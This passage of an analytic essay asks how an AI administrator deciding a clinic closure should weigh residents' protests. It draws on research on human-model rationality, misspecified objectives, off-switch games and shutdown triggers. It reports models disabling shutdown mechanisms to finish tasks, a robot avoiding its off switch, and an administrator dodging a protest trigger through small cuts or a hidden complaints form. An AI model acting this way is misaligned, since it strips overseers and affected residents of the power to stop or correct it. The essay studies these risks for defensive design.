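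They also show that a formula can't identify the legitimate influences by itself, because the same influence can seem desirable if the story about Bob changes and the numbers stay the same. A campaign might turn residents against the closure with a scare story, or with a nurse's explanation that the new centre has no maternity ward. In the administrator's records, both could appear as a meeting followed by a wave of objections.

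A common test for manipulation is whether the influence was hidden, since people who know that somebody is trying to persuade them can resist. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that this test counts some harmless influences as manipulation and misses some real manipulation. A resident may not notice that her neighbour's calm voice helped to convince her, but she hasn't been manipulated. A campaigner who tells her that only a bad mother would accept the closure is manipulating her openly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about where legitimate influence ends and harmful manipulation begins.

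In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that influence is unavoidable, so designers should set limits on it. Their model separates a person's beliefs from her preferences, and the AI system's actions from the design of the interface, for which people are responsible. One limit is that a system should not set a person's immediate wants against her deeper commitments beyond a fixed tolerance. Another is that she should endorse what has happened when she looks back on it. The weakness of this second limit is that a successful campaign to influence her also changes how she looks back, a problem Carroll and colleagues had already identified in judging everything from the end. Kanwal and Tran want to restrict manipulation separately, but someone still has to decide what counts as manipulation.

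A change of mind after a campaign is weak evidence of manipulation, because people also change their minds without a campaign. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Six cases came up repeatedly, and the 404 people who completed three to five sessions gave a different answer to the same case about 6–20% of the time on average, more often when the case was difficult. Some seemed to have simplified their reasoning over time, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but they conclude that choices alone aren't enough to tell the two apart. If 10% of residents switch from supporting the closure to opposing it after a public meeting, the meeting may not have caused the switch.

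An administrator's most practical test is probably whether the campaign told people the truth. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes people who want something different because they have learned new facts from people whose values have changed. The first kind of change is easier to judge because someone can check the facts. If a leaflet falsely claims that the new centre will charge for appointments, the administrator has a reason to discount objections based on that claim, but not the same readers' objections about the journey. If the leaflet is accurate, the fact that it persuaded people is no reason to discount their objections. The administrator can't check a change of values in this way, so it is safer to count the objection.

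The same test should apply to the administrator's own leaflets, and to less visible influences such as the order in which its app shows news about the clinic. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users and changed the emotions they expressed in their posts. The effect on each person was very small, but a small effect can change a council's decision when it is close.

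The administrator can measure its own influence by leaving some randomly chosen neighbourhoods out of the campaign. This approximates Carroll and colleagues' comparison with doing nothing. If 8% of residents object in those neighbourhoods and 4% object in the ones that received leaflets, the campaign has halved the protest. The administrator should use the 8% figure unless someone independent has checked that the leaflets were accurate.

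## Deciding what people can be objecting to

A protest can be genuine, well informed and carefully reasoned and still change nothing if the administrator's model leaves out what the protest is about. The objective space is the set of objectives the model can attribute to people. A designer sets it by choosing what goes into the reward function, such as waiting times and cost. Evidence can change the administrator's estimate of which of these objectives people have, but it can't add a new one.

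### A reason that is not on the list

Suppose the clinic model scores only waiting times and cost, and the administrator has good evidence that the closure would reduce both. Every reward function in the model then counts the closure as a benefit. But ten years ago the council promised donors that it would keep the clinic open, and a resident protests because she wants the council to keep that promise.

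Because nothing in this model could make the closure harmful, the odds of harm start at zero, and no likelihood ratio can raise them. If the designer had put the promise on the list, with even a small starting probability that breaking it would harm residents overall, a few protests could have made a difference. The table assumes that β is 1.8 and that protesters decide independently, and it leaves out the people who stay home.

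| Starting probability that breaking the promise makes the closure harmful | After one protest | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (not on the list) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

If the promise isn't on the list, the administrator can still revise its estimate of the protester's β. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to 1.8 and 0.2. A resident whom the closure helps would protest 14% of the time at the higher value and 45% of the time at the lower one, so her protest raises the probability of the lower value from 0.50 to 0.76. If she protests about three more broken promises, and each of those decisions also cut waits and costs, the probability reaches 0.99. The administrator then treats her as someone who acts almost at random, although she has objected for the same reason every time.

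An administrator that counts protests without reading them can make a different mistake. If it thinks the closure would make waiting times worse with probability 0.20, her protest raises that probability to 0.60. The administrator may then hire another doctor for the new health centre, which does nothing about the promise.

### Robots that people correct for unlisted reasons

Both mistakes also occur in robotics. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. In the paper's example, a person pushes the arm to keep it farther from her. The robot's list of objectives includes distance from the table but not distance from people. Her push also brings the arm closer to the table, so a robot that learns from every push infers that she wants it to stay low.

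Their method estimates a separate β for each push from how efficient it was. If the person had wanted the arm lower, she could have pushed it straight down with less effort. The robot calculates the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the objectives it knows about, then compares this with the actual push:

estimated β = k / (2 × (squared size of the actual push − squared size of the smallest sufficient push))

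Here k is the number of dimensions in a push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. Suppose the actual push has a squared size of 4, in arbitrary units. If a squared size of 3.5 would have been enough, the estimated β is 7. If 0.5 would have been enough, the estimate is 1, which suggests that the person was trying to do something else.

To find out which values of β to expect, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct the robot arm's distance from the table, its distance from their body or the angle of the cup it was carrying. They analysed the corrections with different objectives on the robot's list, and the estimated β was significantly higher when the list included what the person was correcting. The robot uses these results to estimate the probability that a new push concerns something on its list. It learns less from the push when this probability is low, and nothing when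 it is zero.

They then tested the method on 12 people who had never used the robot. The participants corrected an arm that was carrying a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot's list didn't include the thing they were correcting. The robot that estimated β didn't learn the intended lesson in those tasks, but it ended up significantly closer to the desired movement than one with a fixed β. In the other tasks there was no significant difference. Participants also reported that the robot that estimated β learned fewer things they hadn't intended, but they didn't rate it as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding how they wanted it done.

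*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to complete demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table. The three objectives on the robot's list were moving efficiently, staying close to the table and staying away from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct objective. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which wasn't on the list, β was low for every objective.

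The method could also produce a wrong answer with high confidence. When the person started in a different position, some paths that avoided their body also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded that those people cared about the laptop. The same could easily happen with a protest. If the families who donated to the clinic mostly live near it, they would also face the longest journeys to the new centre. An administrator with journey times on its list might attribute their protest to the journeys and offer them a minibus.

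The robot could be unsure even when the right objective was on its list. People who wanted to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually, but the path that scored best in the model dropped to the table immediately. A single demonstration therefore looked like a noisy attempt at any of several objectives, although all 12 together pointed to the right one.

### What a low β can mean

If β is low for every objective on the list, the person may be unreliable or the list may be incomplete. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of how people choose. Their 2020 paper describes several ways a robot could respond to a low β, and each has an equivalent for the clinic.

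| Response to a low β | What would happen in the clinic case |
|---|---|
| Discard the input and carry on | The closure goes ahead as if nobody had protested |
| Plan from an estimate that the input has barely changed | The closure goes ahead, because the earlier estimate favoured it |
| Give priority to the objectives that explain people's behaviour best | The plan concentrates even more on waiting times and cost |
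| Stop and ask | The closure waits until somebody finds out what the protest is about |

Learning less is a reasonable precaution for a robot arm, because if the arm ignores a push it can't interpret, the person can push again. An administrator that learns less from a protest avoids hiring a doctor nobody asked for, but it also ignores the objection and closes the clinic, which is much harder to undo.

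The pattern of people's answers can help show which explanation is right. Suppose the council surveys a random sample of 40 residents for whom the closure would improve every score on the list, and 38 say they oppose it. If they were answering at random, the chance of 38 or more opposing it would be less than one in a billion, so noise is not a credible explanation. A shared bias, a false belief or a missing objective could still explain the result, and reading residents' letters is probably the quickest way to find out which.

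Until someone has done this, the administrator's records should describe a low β as a poor match between the protest and the list, not as a fact about the resident.

### What stopping to ask requires

The administrator needs a threshold for deciding when a protest is unexplained. Bobu and colleagues suggest setting it with a few simulated examples. A council could use past objections whose reasons it already knows, leave some of those reasons off the list, and see how far β falls.

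The question also has to allow answers that aren't on the list. Asking residents whether they care more about waiting times or cost would never reveal the promise. The council could instead ask, "What would have to change for you to accept this decision?" A resident who asks for another doctor is talking about something in the model, while one who answers "Nothing, because you gave your word" is raising an objection the model leaves out.

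Newer research makes a robot's questions easier to answer. Merker and colleagues point out that earlier methods responded to a poorly taught objective by asking for more demonstrations, although the person had already struggled to give good ones. Their robot instead shows the person two movements and asks which is better. It starts with high confidence about the objectives the person taught well, low confidence about those the person neglected, and near certainty that objectives irrelevant to the task have no weight. In simulations where the robot could ask only a few questions, this starting point improved results by up to 30.8% over a standard method. It also helped in a study with people, as did telling participants which objectives to focus on.

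This method could help a council that knows what residents think about waiting times but not about journeys. It would not discover the ten-year-old promise, because it needs a list of candidate objectives from the start. Designers can write the list, learn it from data or have a language model generate it from a task description. Merker and colleagues also use a language model to judge which objectives are irrelevant. If the model judged the promise irrelevant to health planning, the administrator would start out nearly certain that it didn't matter and would have little reason to ask about it.

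Finally, someone needs the authority to add an objective and rerun the calculation, and the clinic has to stay open in the meantime. If the closure date is fixed, the answers may arrive too late to affect the decision.

### Promises, consultation and rule by machine

Some objections are hard to add to a model even after the council has understood them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* explains that a standard reward function scores each moment and adds up the scores. Earlier events count only if the designer has included them in the description of the present. Suppose two towns with identical clinics, waiting times and budgets both close their clinics, but only one council had promised to keep its clinic open. A reward function that describes only the clinics, waits and budgets gives both closures the same score. A designer can fix this by recording the promise as a current fact about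 the town or by using a formal language for goals that extend over time, but both solutions require someone to have thought of promises.

The designer must then decide how much a promise is worth compared with a shorter wait. The same paper argues that people sometimes can't rank two options because the options are good or bad in such different ways. A resident may be unable to say how many days off the waiting list would make up for a broken promise, but a single score requires an answer. The paper suggests keeping separate scores, which makes hard choices visible. The administrator could then report that the closure scores better on waiting times and cost but worse on keeping the promise, and let the council choose.

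Objections about consultation concern how the council reached its decision. Suppose closing the clinic is worth +1 to residents, and consulting them would lower that value by 0.05 without changing the outcome. A model that scores only outcomes gives the closure 0.95 with consultation and 1 without it. If a resident complains that nobody asked her, she is objecting to an omission that raised the score. The designer could give consultation a value of its own, but would have to do so before the decision, because an administrator that learns about the objection after closing the clinic can apologise or start again, but can't consult people before the original decision.

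A resident who objects to being ruled by a machine would object just as strongly if the administrator kept the clinic open. Her protest is therefore no evidence about whether the closure would do harm, so a likelihood ratio of 1 is correct for that question. Adding her objection to the model's list makes no difference if the administrator can only close the clinic or keep it, because the objection counts equally against both options. The model also needs the option of handing the decision to elected councillors. Even then, the administrator would be judging a complaint about its own authority, so people should hear and decide these objections.

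### How long the list should be

A designer might try to avoid this by listing everything residents could care about. One drawback is that the administrator would learn more slowly. In the demonstration study, each of the three objectives could have one of three weights, which gave the robot 19 distinct combinations. Ten objectives with the same three weights would give 58,025 combinations. Since each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possibilities, an administrator would need at least 5 error-free answers to find the right combination among 19, and at least 16 to find it among 58,025. If residents picked the better answer 86% of the time, as they do in the clinic case with β = 1.8, those minimums would rise to 11 and 39. These figures assume ideal questions, so real surveys would need more answers.

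A long list of objectives also makes its own gaps harder to notice, because at least one objective will fit almost any protest, and so β rarely looks low. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem, since the robot may mistake a missing objective for slight noise. Only a large and varied set of observations makes it unlikely that one wrong objective will explain everything. An unlimited list would even include the wish to do exactly what one does, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed can fit any behaviour.

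A designer can even use extra objectives to dismiss a protest. Suppose the designer adds enjoyment of protesting as a possible objective, and assumes that 30% of residents would protest for this reason whatever the closure did to them. With β = 1.8 for everyone else, the likelihood ratio of a protest falls from 6.05 to 2.3, and the probability of harm after one protest falls from 0.60 to 0.36. The administrator now closes the clinic without assuming that anyone made a mistake.

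A moderate list with some probability reserved for "something we have left out" is probably the best compromise. If the designer reserves 0.05, two independent protests with unlisted reasons would raise it to 0.66, as in the earlier table. The designer has to guess how likely people are to protest for an unknown reason, so this figure is too uncertain for the council to use in deciding whether to close the clinic, but the council can use it to decide when to stop and ask.

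### Protest as a claim on those in power

Some philosophers' work suggests a more basic objection, which a better list would not answer. A protester addresses the people in power and expects them to justify themselves or change course. On this view, an administrator that treats her protest as data has misunderstood what she is doing, even if it estimates the harm correctly.

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted two ways of regarding another person. We usually treat people as participants in a relationship, whom we can resent, thank and argue with. If we take the "objective attitude", we see a person as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". According to Open University teaching material, Strawson considers this attitude appropriate towards people who are not fully responsible because of who or how they are, such as children or addicts.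 The material contrasts them with people who are generally responsible but were temporarily not themselves.

Strawson was writing about moral responsibility, but the comparison with β is uncomfortable. An administrator that assigns a low β to one protest treats the resident as temporarily not herself, and if it does so for everything she does, it puts her in the same group as the child and the addict. Strawson thought that we can't reason with someone we regard in this way and can at most pretend to.

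In *The Epistemology of Protest* (2023), José Medina argues that citizens and institutions have a duty to give protests proper uptake, which means recognising them as political communication and engaging with what protesters are trying to say. People can silence a protest by refusing to hear it as one, even if they let everyone speak. Medina also thinks that protest movements can change what a society is able to imagine. If so, some of the most important protests will be about things that no designer thought to list as possible objections.

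*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes a related proposal, that the standards AI systems follow should be justified to everyone with a stake in them, on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. Systems that exercise power over people should also meet standards of legitimacy, not just fairness. Correctly estimating what residents want does not provide this justification. If the administrator raises its estimate of the probability of harm to 0.60 and drops the closure, the resident gets what she asked for, but nobody has told her whether the council considers itself bound by its promises.

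A defender of inference can reply that a claim can be answered and still be evidence. If someone complains that a friend broke a promise, the friend owes her an answer and has also learned that the promise mattered to her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* itself treats the preferences people express as information about what they value. Strawson, too, accepted that we can sometimes take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults, for instance as an aid to policy. He thought that people can't keep it up for long, but that limit doesn't apply to software.

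The two approaches have different weaknesses, which become clear in the clinic case.

| Situation | If the protest is only evidence | If the protest is only a claim |
|---|---|---|
| A resident correctly says that waits will get longer | It raises the probability of harm and may stop the closure | Someone has to answer her, which should include checking the waiting times |
| She says the council is breaking a promise | It counts only if the promise is on the list | The council has to keep the promise or justify breaking it, even if she is the only protester |
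| She objects to rule by a machine | It can't help the administrator choose between closing and keeping the clinic | Councillors have to justify the arrangement or end it |
| She objects to everything, and the model gives her a β of 0 | It has no weight | She still gets an answer |
| The closure would harm her, but she is afraid to protest | Other evidence, such as her use of the clinic, may reveal the harm | She has made no claim, so there is nothing to answer |

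The last row is the best argument against giving up inference, because a council that only answered claims would favour people who feel safe making them. The rows about the promise and the frequent objector show why inference isn't enough. A council can use both approaches if it never lets the estimated weight of an objection determine whether the person gets an answer. An official who reads the objections in order to answer them can also record reasons missing from the model.

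Answering 1,000 different letters at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, or almost seven weeks for one full-time official. Identical letters can share a reply, and a language model could draft some of the other replies. But a resident who objects to being ruled by a machine has an obvious reason to reject an answer written by one. A polite reply is also worth little if nothing she writes could affect the closure, so the official should tell her who can still change the decision and what would persuade them.

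## Deciding when an objection stops the administrator

So far, the administrator has dropped the closure whenever its estimated probability of harm rose above 0.50. It could also let residents decide before it closes anything, and the designer has to specify when it should. Research on whether a robot should let a person switch it off addresses the same choice.

### Close the clinic, keep it or let residents decide

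*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to serve a person but is unsure what she wants. The robot can act immediately and bypass her, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches the robot off.

In the clinic case, suppose the closure is worth +1 to residents if it helps them and −1 if it harms them, and keeping the clinic is worth 0. Let h be the probability the administrator assigns to the closure harming residents, and q the probability that a resident makes the right choice if she gets to decide.

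value of closing = (1 − h) − h = 1 − 2h

value of keeping the clinic = 0

value of letting her decide = q(1 − h) − (1 − q)h = q − h

The last line adds up the helpful closures she correctly allows and the harmful ones she allows by mistake. If h is below one half, closing beats keeping, so letting her decide is best only if q − h > 1 − 2h, or q > 1 − h. At h = 0.20, she has to be right more than 80% of the time.

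In the Boltzmann model, q = e^β / (e^β + 1), so the condition becomes e^β > (1 − h)/h. At h = 0.20 this is e^β > 4, which is also the threshold for one protest to stop the closure in the base case. The thresholds match because letting her decide changes the outcome only if she objects, and her objection is worth obeying only if, given that objection, the closure is more likely to harm than help.

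| Probability of harm (h) | Value of closing | Value of letting her decide (β = 1.8) | How often she must be right | β this requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 90% | 2.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 95% | 2.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 99% | 4.60 |

A resident with β = 1.8 gets to decide at h = 0.20 but not at h = 0.10, although she is equally reliable in both cases. The more confident the administrator is in its plan, the more reliable a resident has to be to stop the plan.

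The example assumes that a harmful closure would hurt residents as much as a helpful one would benefit them. If the harm were ten times the benefit, a resident at h = 0.05 would need to be right only about 66% of the time, so letting residents decide would be easier to justify. Asking more residents would also help. Residents with β = 0.2 are each right just 55% of the time, but a majority vote of 1,001 of them would be right more than 99.9% of the time if they decide independently and the closure affects them all in the same way.

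### What the off-switch theorems assume

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting if the person always chooses correctly. If the robot also thinks its plan could turn out well or badly, waiting is strictly better. But a robot that is certain what the person wants has a reason to wait only if she never makes a mistake. In the clinic case, h = 0 requires q = 1.

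The paper's example of a person who shouldn't have an off switch is a toddler alone in a self-driving car. For people between these extremes, it uses the Boltzmann model, with β in the reverse convention. If the robot's belief about the value of its plan follows a bell curve, its incentive to wait is:

(variance of the belief × average responsiveness of the person) − (size of the expected value × probability that she overrules the robot)

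Responsiveness is how much more likely she is to allow the plan when its value rises slightly. If she presses the switch at random, the first term is zero and only the loss from her interference remains. An administrator that models her protest as noise therefore has a reason to act without asking.

A designer could encourage waiting by making the administrator less certain than its evidence warrants, but this can lead to worse results on average. Suppose the real probability of harm is 0.05 and the designer sets the administrator's estimate at 0.30. The administrator then lets a resident with β = 1.8 decide, which gives an average value of 0.81, whereas closing would give 0.90. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that this kind of loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

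### When disobedience pays

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a person. The robot either follows each order or does what it thinks she would really prefer. The paper defines the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage as the extra reward it earns on average compared with always obeying.

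They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model can learn from her orders and then correct some of them. In their simulations, which gave the robot ten actions and ten features of each action to consider, obedience fell as the robot learned, until it followed orders only when they were the best choice. The less rational the person was, the more the robot eventually gained from autonomy, but the longer this took.

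An administrator following this pattern would give residents' objections the most influence in its first decisions and less as it gained experience. That would benefit residents if it had learned what they want, but they would have trouble telling whether it had or had only become more confident in a mistaken model.

Early obedience also depends on how the robot estimates the reward function. The best possible robot uses Bayes' rule, as the administrator does. Maximum likelihood, which takes less computation, ignores the prior and picks whichever reward function makes the orders most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that a maximum-likelihood robot follows the first order whenever some reward function in its model makes that order the best choice. A Bayesian robot may not, because its prior can outweigh the order.

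In the two-option clinic case, a maximum-likelihood administrator would ignore the starting odds of 1 to 4. For every β above zero, a protest is more probable if the closure harms residents than if it helps them. One protest, even an accidental click on a petition, would therefore stop the closure, however unreliable the administrator thought residents were.

Milli and colleagues also prove that a wrong β doesn't change what the maximum-likelihood robot does, but can change what the Bayesian robot does. The proof relies on the robot being able to rescale its reward estimates, which cancels the error in β. A designer who fixes the stakes in advance prevents this rescaling, so an error in β can change the result. In the earlier case of 1,000 protesters, 99,000 silent residents and a protest cost of 3, the log-likelihood total is +979 with β = 1.8, so maximum likelihood favours harm, but −1,611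 with β = 1.5, so it favours help.

Errors in the list of what people care about have a more predictable effect. A simulated robot with irrelevant features on its list was more obedient than one with the correct list, and still did better than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with features missing from its list was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a longer list, although a long list also slows learning and can make missing features harder to notice.

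To detect missing features, they made the robot obey the first ten orders while checking how many it could explain when it considered each order separately. If it often couldn't explain them, it kept obeying. This improved its results when features were missing and did not worsen them when none were. A council could similarly let objections stop the administrator's first ten decisions and check how many of those objections the model could explain.

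Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an error that this check would miss. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It predicts every order perfectly during the trial period, then always performs the bad action. Similarly, an AI administrator might record both shortening a clinic's hours and closing it as "reduced service". If residents repeatedly accepted shorter hours, its predictions would look accurate, and it could then close the clinic because it predicted that they would accept "reduced service".

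### What each side knows, and what asking costs

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) removes that assumption and finds that a robot can have good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

In their example, an assistant writes code to delete files on a user's computer. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the code suits. Code for the new system crashes the old one, for a payoff of -5, while code for the old system merely fails on the new one, for a payoff of -1. Code that suits the system has a payoff of 3 on the old one and 5 on the new one. If the assistant always asks, the best average payoff is 1. If it asks only about new-system code and runs old-system code without asking,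 the average rises to 1.75.

She also learns which code the assistant has written from its choice to ask. Garber and colleagues show that giving her more information, or letting the assistant send a limited message, can make the assistant ask less often, because the two can then coordinate in new ways. But if the assistant can share everything it knows, always leaving the decision to her is one of the best policies. An administrator with private data on the new health centre's safety may therefore have a reason to overrule residents who haven't seen it. Publishing the data in a form they can use would remove that reason.

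This result assumes that asking has no downside and that the person is rational. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon examine both assumptions in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). In their version, a person sends the robot a set of her preferences, which the robot uses to estimate how much she values its plan. When she makes random errors, the robot leaves the decision to her only if it is still uncertain about what she wants.

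In 1,000 simulations, a robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never left the decision to the person. Robots that also tracked uncertainty, using one of three methods, sometimes did, and the three methods produced broadly similar decisions. An auditor therefore has reason to check whether the administrator stores a range of possible values for the closure or just one score.

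If asking lowers the payoff, a robot with no uncertainty doesn't ask even a perfectly rational person. In the clinic case, a consultation that lowers residents' payoff by 0.05 raises the required reliability at h = 0.20 from 80% to 85%. A resident with β = 1.8 would still qualify, but a slightly larger loss would rule her out.

People can also look unreliable because the question is badly designed. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves that someone forced to choose between options she can't rank will appear to make random errors, since she may choose differently next time. A resident who can't weigh a broken promise against shorter waits might sign a petition one month and not the next. An administrator that forced her to choose would infer a low β and become less willing to let her decide. Letting her answer "can't compare"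 would avoid this.

All these results come from theory and simulation, and none of them shows how a deployed administrator would treat protests.

### When learning uses up the uncertainty

If deference depends on uncertainty, it may disappear as the administrator learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this as the problem of "fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI system that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People try to switch it off because they don't want a universe of paperclips. The system is uncertain only about the colour, so it asks them their favourite colour and carries on.

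A system that expects to learn more can refuse to stop, gather the information it lacks and then act on it, an option that the basic off-switch game leaves out. Suppose the administrator could find out for certain whether the closure would help. Investigating and then deciding for itself would be worth 0.80, because it would close the clinic only in the 80% of cases where that helps. Letting a resident with β = 1.8 decide is worth 0.66.

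Ordinary learning has a similar effect. Suppose the administrator finds three independent pieces of evidence for the closure, each of which halves the odds of harm. The reliability it requires of a resident rises from 80% to 89%, then 94% and finally 97%. Her objection can no longer stop the closure, even though she is as reliable as before.

Yudkowsky was criticising the assistance game, in which an AI system tries to serve a person whose wants it has to learn. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues in Berkeley favour this approach. According to Astral Codex Ten, Russell replied that such a system would let people switch it off after all, for the reasons given in the original paper. He said it would start with a weak prior, which leaves many possible goals open, and converge on an answer gradually. He also argued that specifying how to learn what people want is real progress,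 just as writing a square-root algorithm is better than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a learning rule could be much simpler than a full description of human values, but said this didn't mean anyone knew a correct one. If the rule is wrong, the system will learn the wrong goal and have no reason to stop.

Russell's position is sound if the prior includes what people actually want and the human model is accurate enough for the system to learn it. Deference would then disappear only when stopping the system would be a mistake. The clinic case shows which errors break this condition. In the earlier example, the closure harms 20 unbiased residents with a real β of 1.8, protesting has no downside for them, and 17 of them protest.

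| Error in the human model | Probability of harm after 17 protests and 3 silences | How often a resident must be right to stop the closure |
|---|---|---|
| None | above 0.99 | The administrator already drops it |
| β is 0.2 instead of 1.8 | 0.80 | The administrator already drops it |
| An imaginary push of 3 towards protesting | below 0.00001 | More than 99.999% of the time |
| What they object to is not on the list | 0 | Always |

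If β is wrong, the evidence still moves the administrator in the right direction, but more weakly, so enough of it would eventually correct the error. With an imaginary push or a missing objective, more evidence makes the administrator more confident in the closure or leaves it just as certain. People most need to be able to stop the administrator in these cases, because its own calculation favors continuing.

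### A stop that works even if the model is wrong

Researchers disagree about whether it is good for a system to ignore a shutdown command from someone who may be mistaken. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Milli and colleagues consider this a feature, while Carey considers it a bug. Carey argues that a shutdown button is for situations where everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on a correct prior, reward function and list of actions.

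His example is a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a minus sign in the wrong place, so that the robot counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. In 5% of cases, the robot therefore takes the risky action when it is disastrous, whatever the person orders. This alone lowers the average outcome by 2.5, more than the other cases can add. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and switch the robot off if it does anything else, for an average outcome of 0.9.

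The hard-coded switch fails if the robot can avoid situations in which the switch works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose works only if avoiding the switch leaves it at least slightly worse off. Carey instead proposes a small, separate program that monitors for shutdown commands, overrides everything else and is simple enough to verify. The rest of the system should have some incentive to keep this program and none to remove it.

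Two papers from 2025 support separating the stop from the ordinary score. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across the problems it considers, maximising a single reward function can't satisfy five standard criteria for an AI system that accepts correction, and proposes separate rewards in a strict order of priority. In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues also put the shutdown instruction above the task, so no improvement in waiting times could outweigh an order to stop.

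A written instruction may not be enough if a language model runs the administrator. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and others in which several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over other instructions. The council should therefore keep control of a step the closure requires, such as signing the order that ends the clinic's lease.

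### Pauses, votes and vetoes

A council can base this kind of stop on the number of objections. Similarly, in Switzerland, 50,000 signatures collected within 100 days force a binding national vote on a federal law. The trigger doesn't depend on β, a bias score or a theory about who organised the campaign. The table compares three such rules for the town of 100,000 with one that applies even if nobody objects.

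| Rule | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 500 objections delay the closure for 60 days while officials review the reasons | Helpful decisions take longer, and officials may change nothing |
| Vote | 500 objections send the closure to a town vote | It takes money and time, and a majority can outvote the people who would lose most |
| Veto | 500 objections cancel the closure | 0.5% of residents can block a decision that helps everyone else |
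| Approval | Councillors must approve every closure, whether or not anyone objects | It takes up their time, and they may approve closures out of habit |

Although the trigger doesn't use the human model, whether it works depends on how people behave. The next table gives the expected number of objectors for residents with β = 1.8 and shows which closures would trigger a pause.

| Real cost of objecting | Objectors if the closure harms / helps | Trigger at 100 | Trigger at 500 | Trigger at 2,000 |
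|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 / 2,660 | Both | Both | Both |
| 2 | 14,190 / 450 | Both | Harmful only | Harmful only |
| 3 | 2,660 / 75 | Harmful only | Harmful only | Harmful only |
| 4 | 450 / 12 | Harmful only | Neither | Neither |

A low trigger produces false alarms when objecting is easy, while a high one misses harmful closures when people are afraid to object. A trigger of 500 works at two of the four levels of difficulty in objecting. At the highest level, residents need another safeguard, such as compulsory approval or a secret ballot.

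False alarms matter because the officials who review paused decisions also make mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 decisions are harmful and the officials judge 80% of them correctly, whether harmful or helpful. If they review all 100, they stop 16 harmful decisions but also 16 helpful ones, so residents gain nothing and face delays. If the trigger pauses only the 20 harmful decisions and five helpful ones, the officials still stop 16 harmful decisions but only one helpful one.

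A pause gives small groups less power than a veto, but they could use repeated pauses to block a decision indefinitely. The council can prevent this by allowing one pause per decision unless new facts emerge. It also has to verify signatures, since a fixed number gives people a reason to forge them. If only 300 patients use a clinic, all of them could object and still fall short of the required 500 signatures, so the rule should also apply when, say, 10% of the clinic's patients object.

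The administrator may be able to avoid the trigger, as Carey's robot avoids its off switch. It could cut the clinic's hours by a tenth every few months, with no single cut large enough to provoke 500 objections, or it could make the complaints form harder to find. To prevent this, the council can add up objections to related cuts over several years and have its own staff run the form and count the responses. The administrator can still estimate how much evidence of harm each objection provides, but the pause should begin when the staff count 500 objections, regardless of that estimate.

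## Testing whether the finished model leaves protest any weight

A pause protects residents from a faulty model of human error, but it doesn't show where the fault is. An auditor can look for it by running a copy of the finished administrator on invented protests and old records, and under altered assumptions. The audit has five steps, starting with the quickest.

### Step 1: find a protest that would reverse the decision

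The auditor first asks what size or kind of protest, if any, would make the administrator keep the clinic open. The auditor gives the copy a series of invented files, from a single letter up to an objection from every resident, and records the probability of harm each time. The files should include marches, refusals to comply, repeated protests by one person and a letter from a nurse with new facts. The auditor needs to run these tests as well as read the documentation, because the software may not match it.

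The table gives the answer for several versions of the clinic model in a town of 100,000.

| Human model | Smallest protest that stops the closure |
|---|---|
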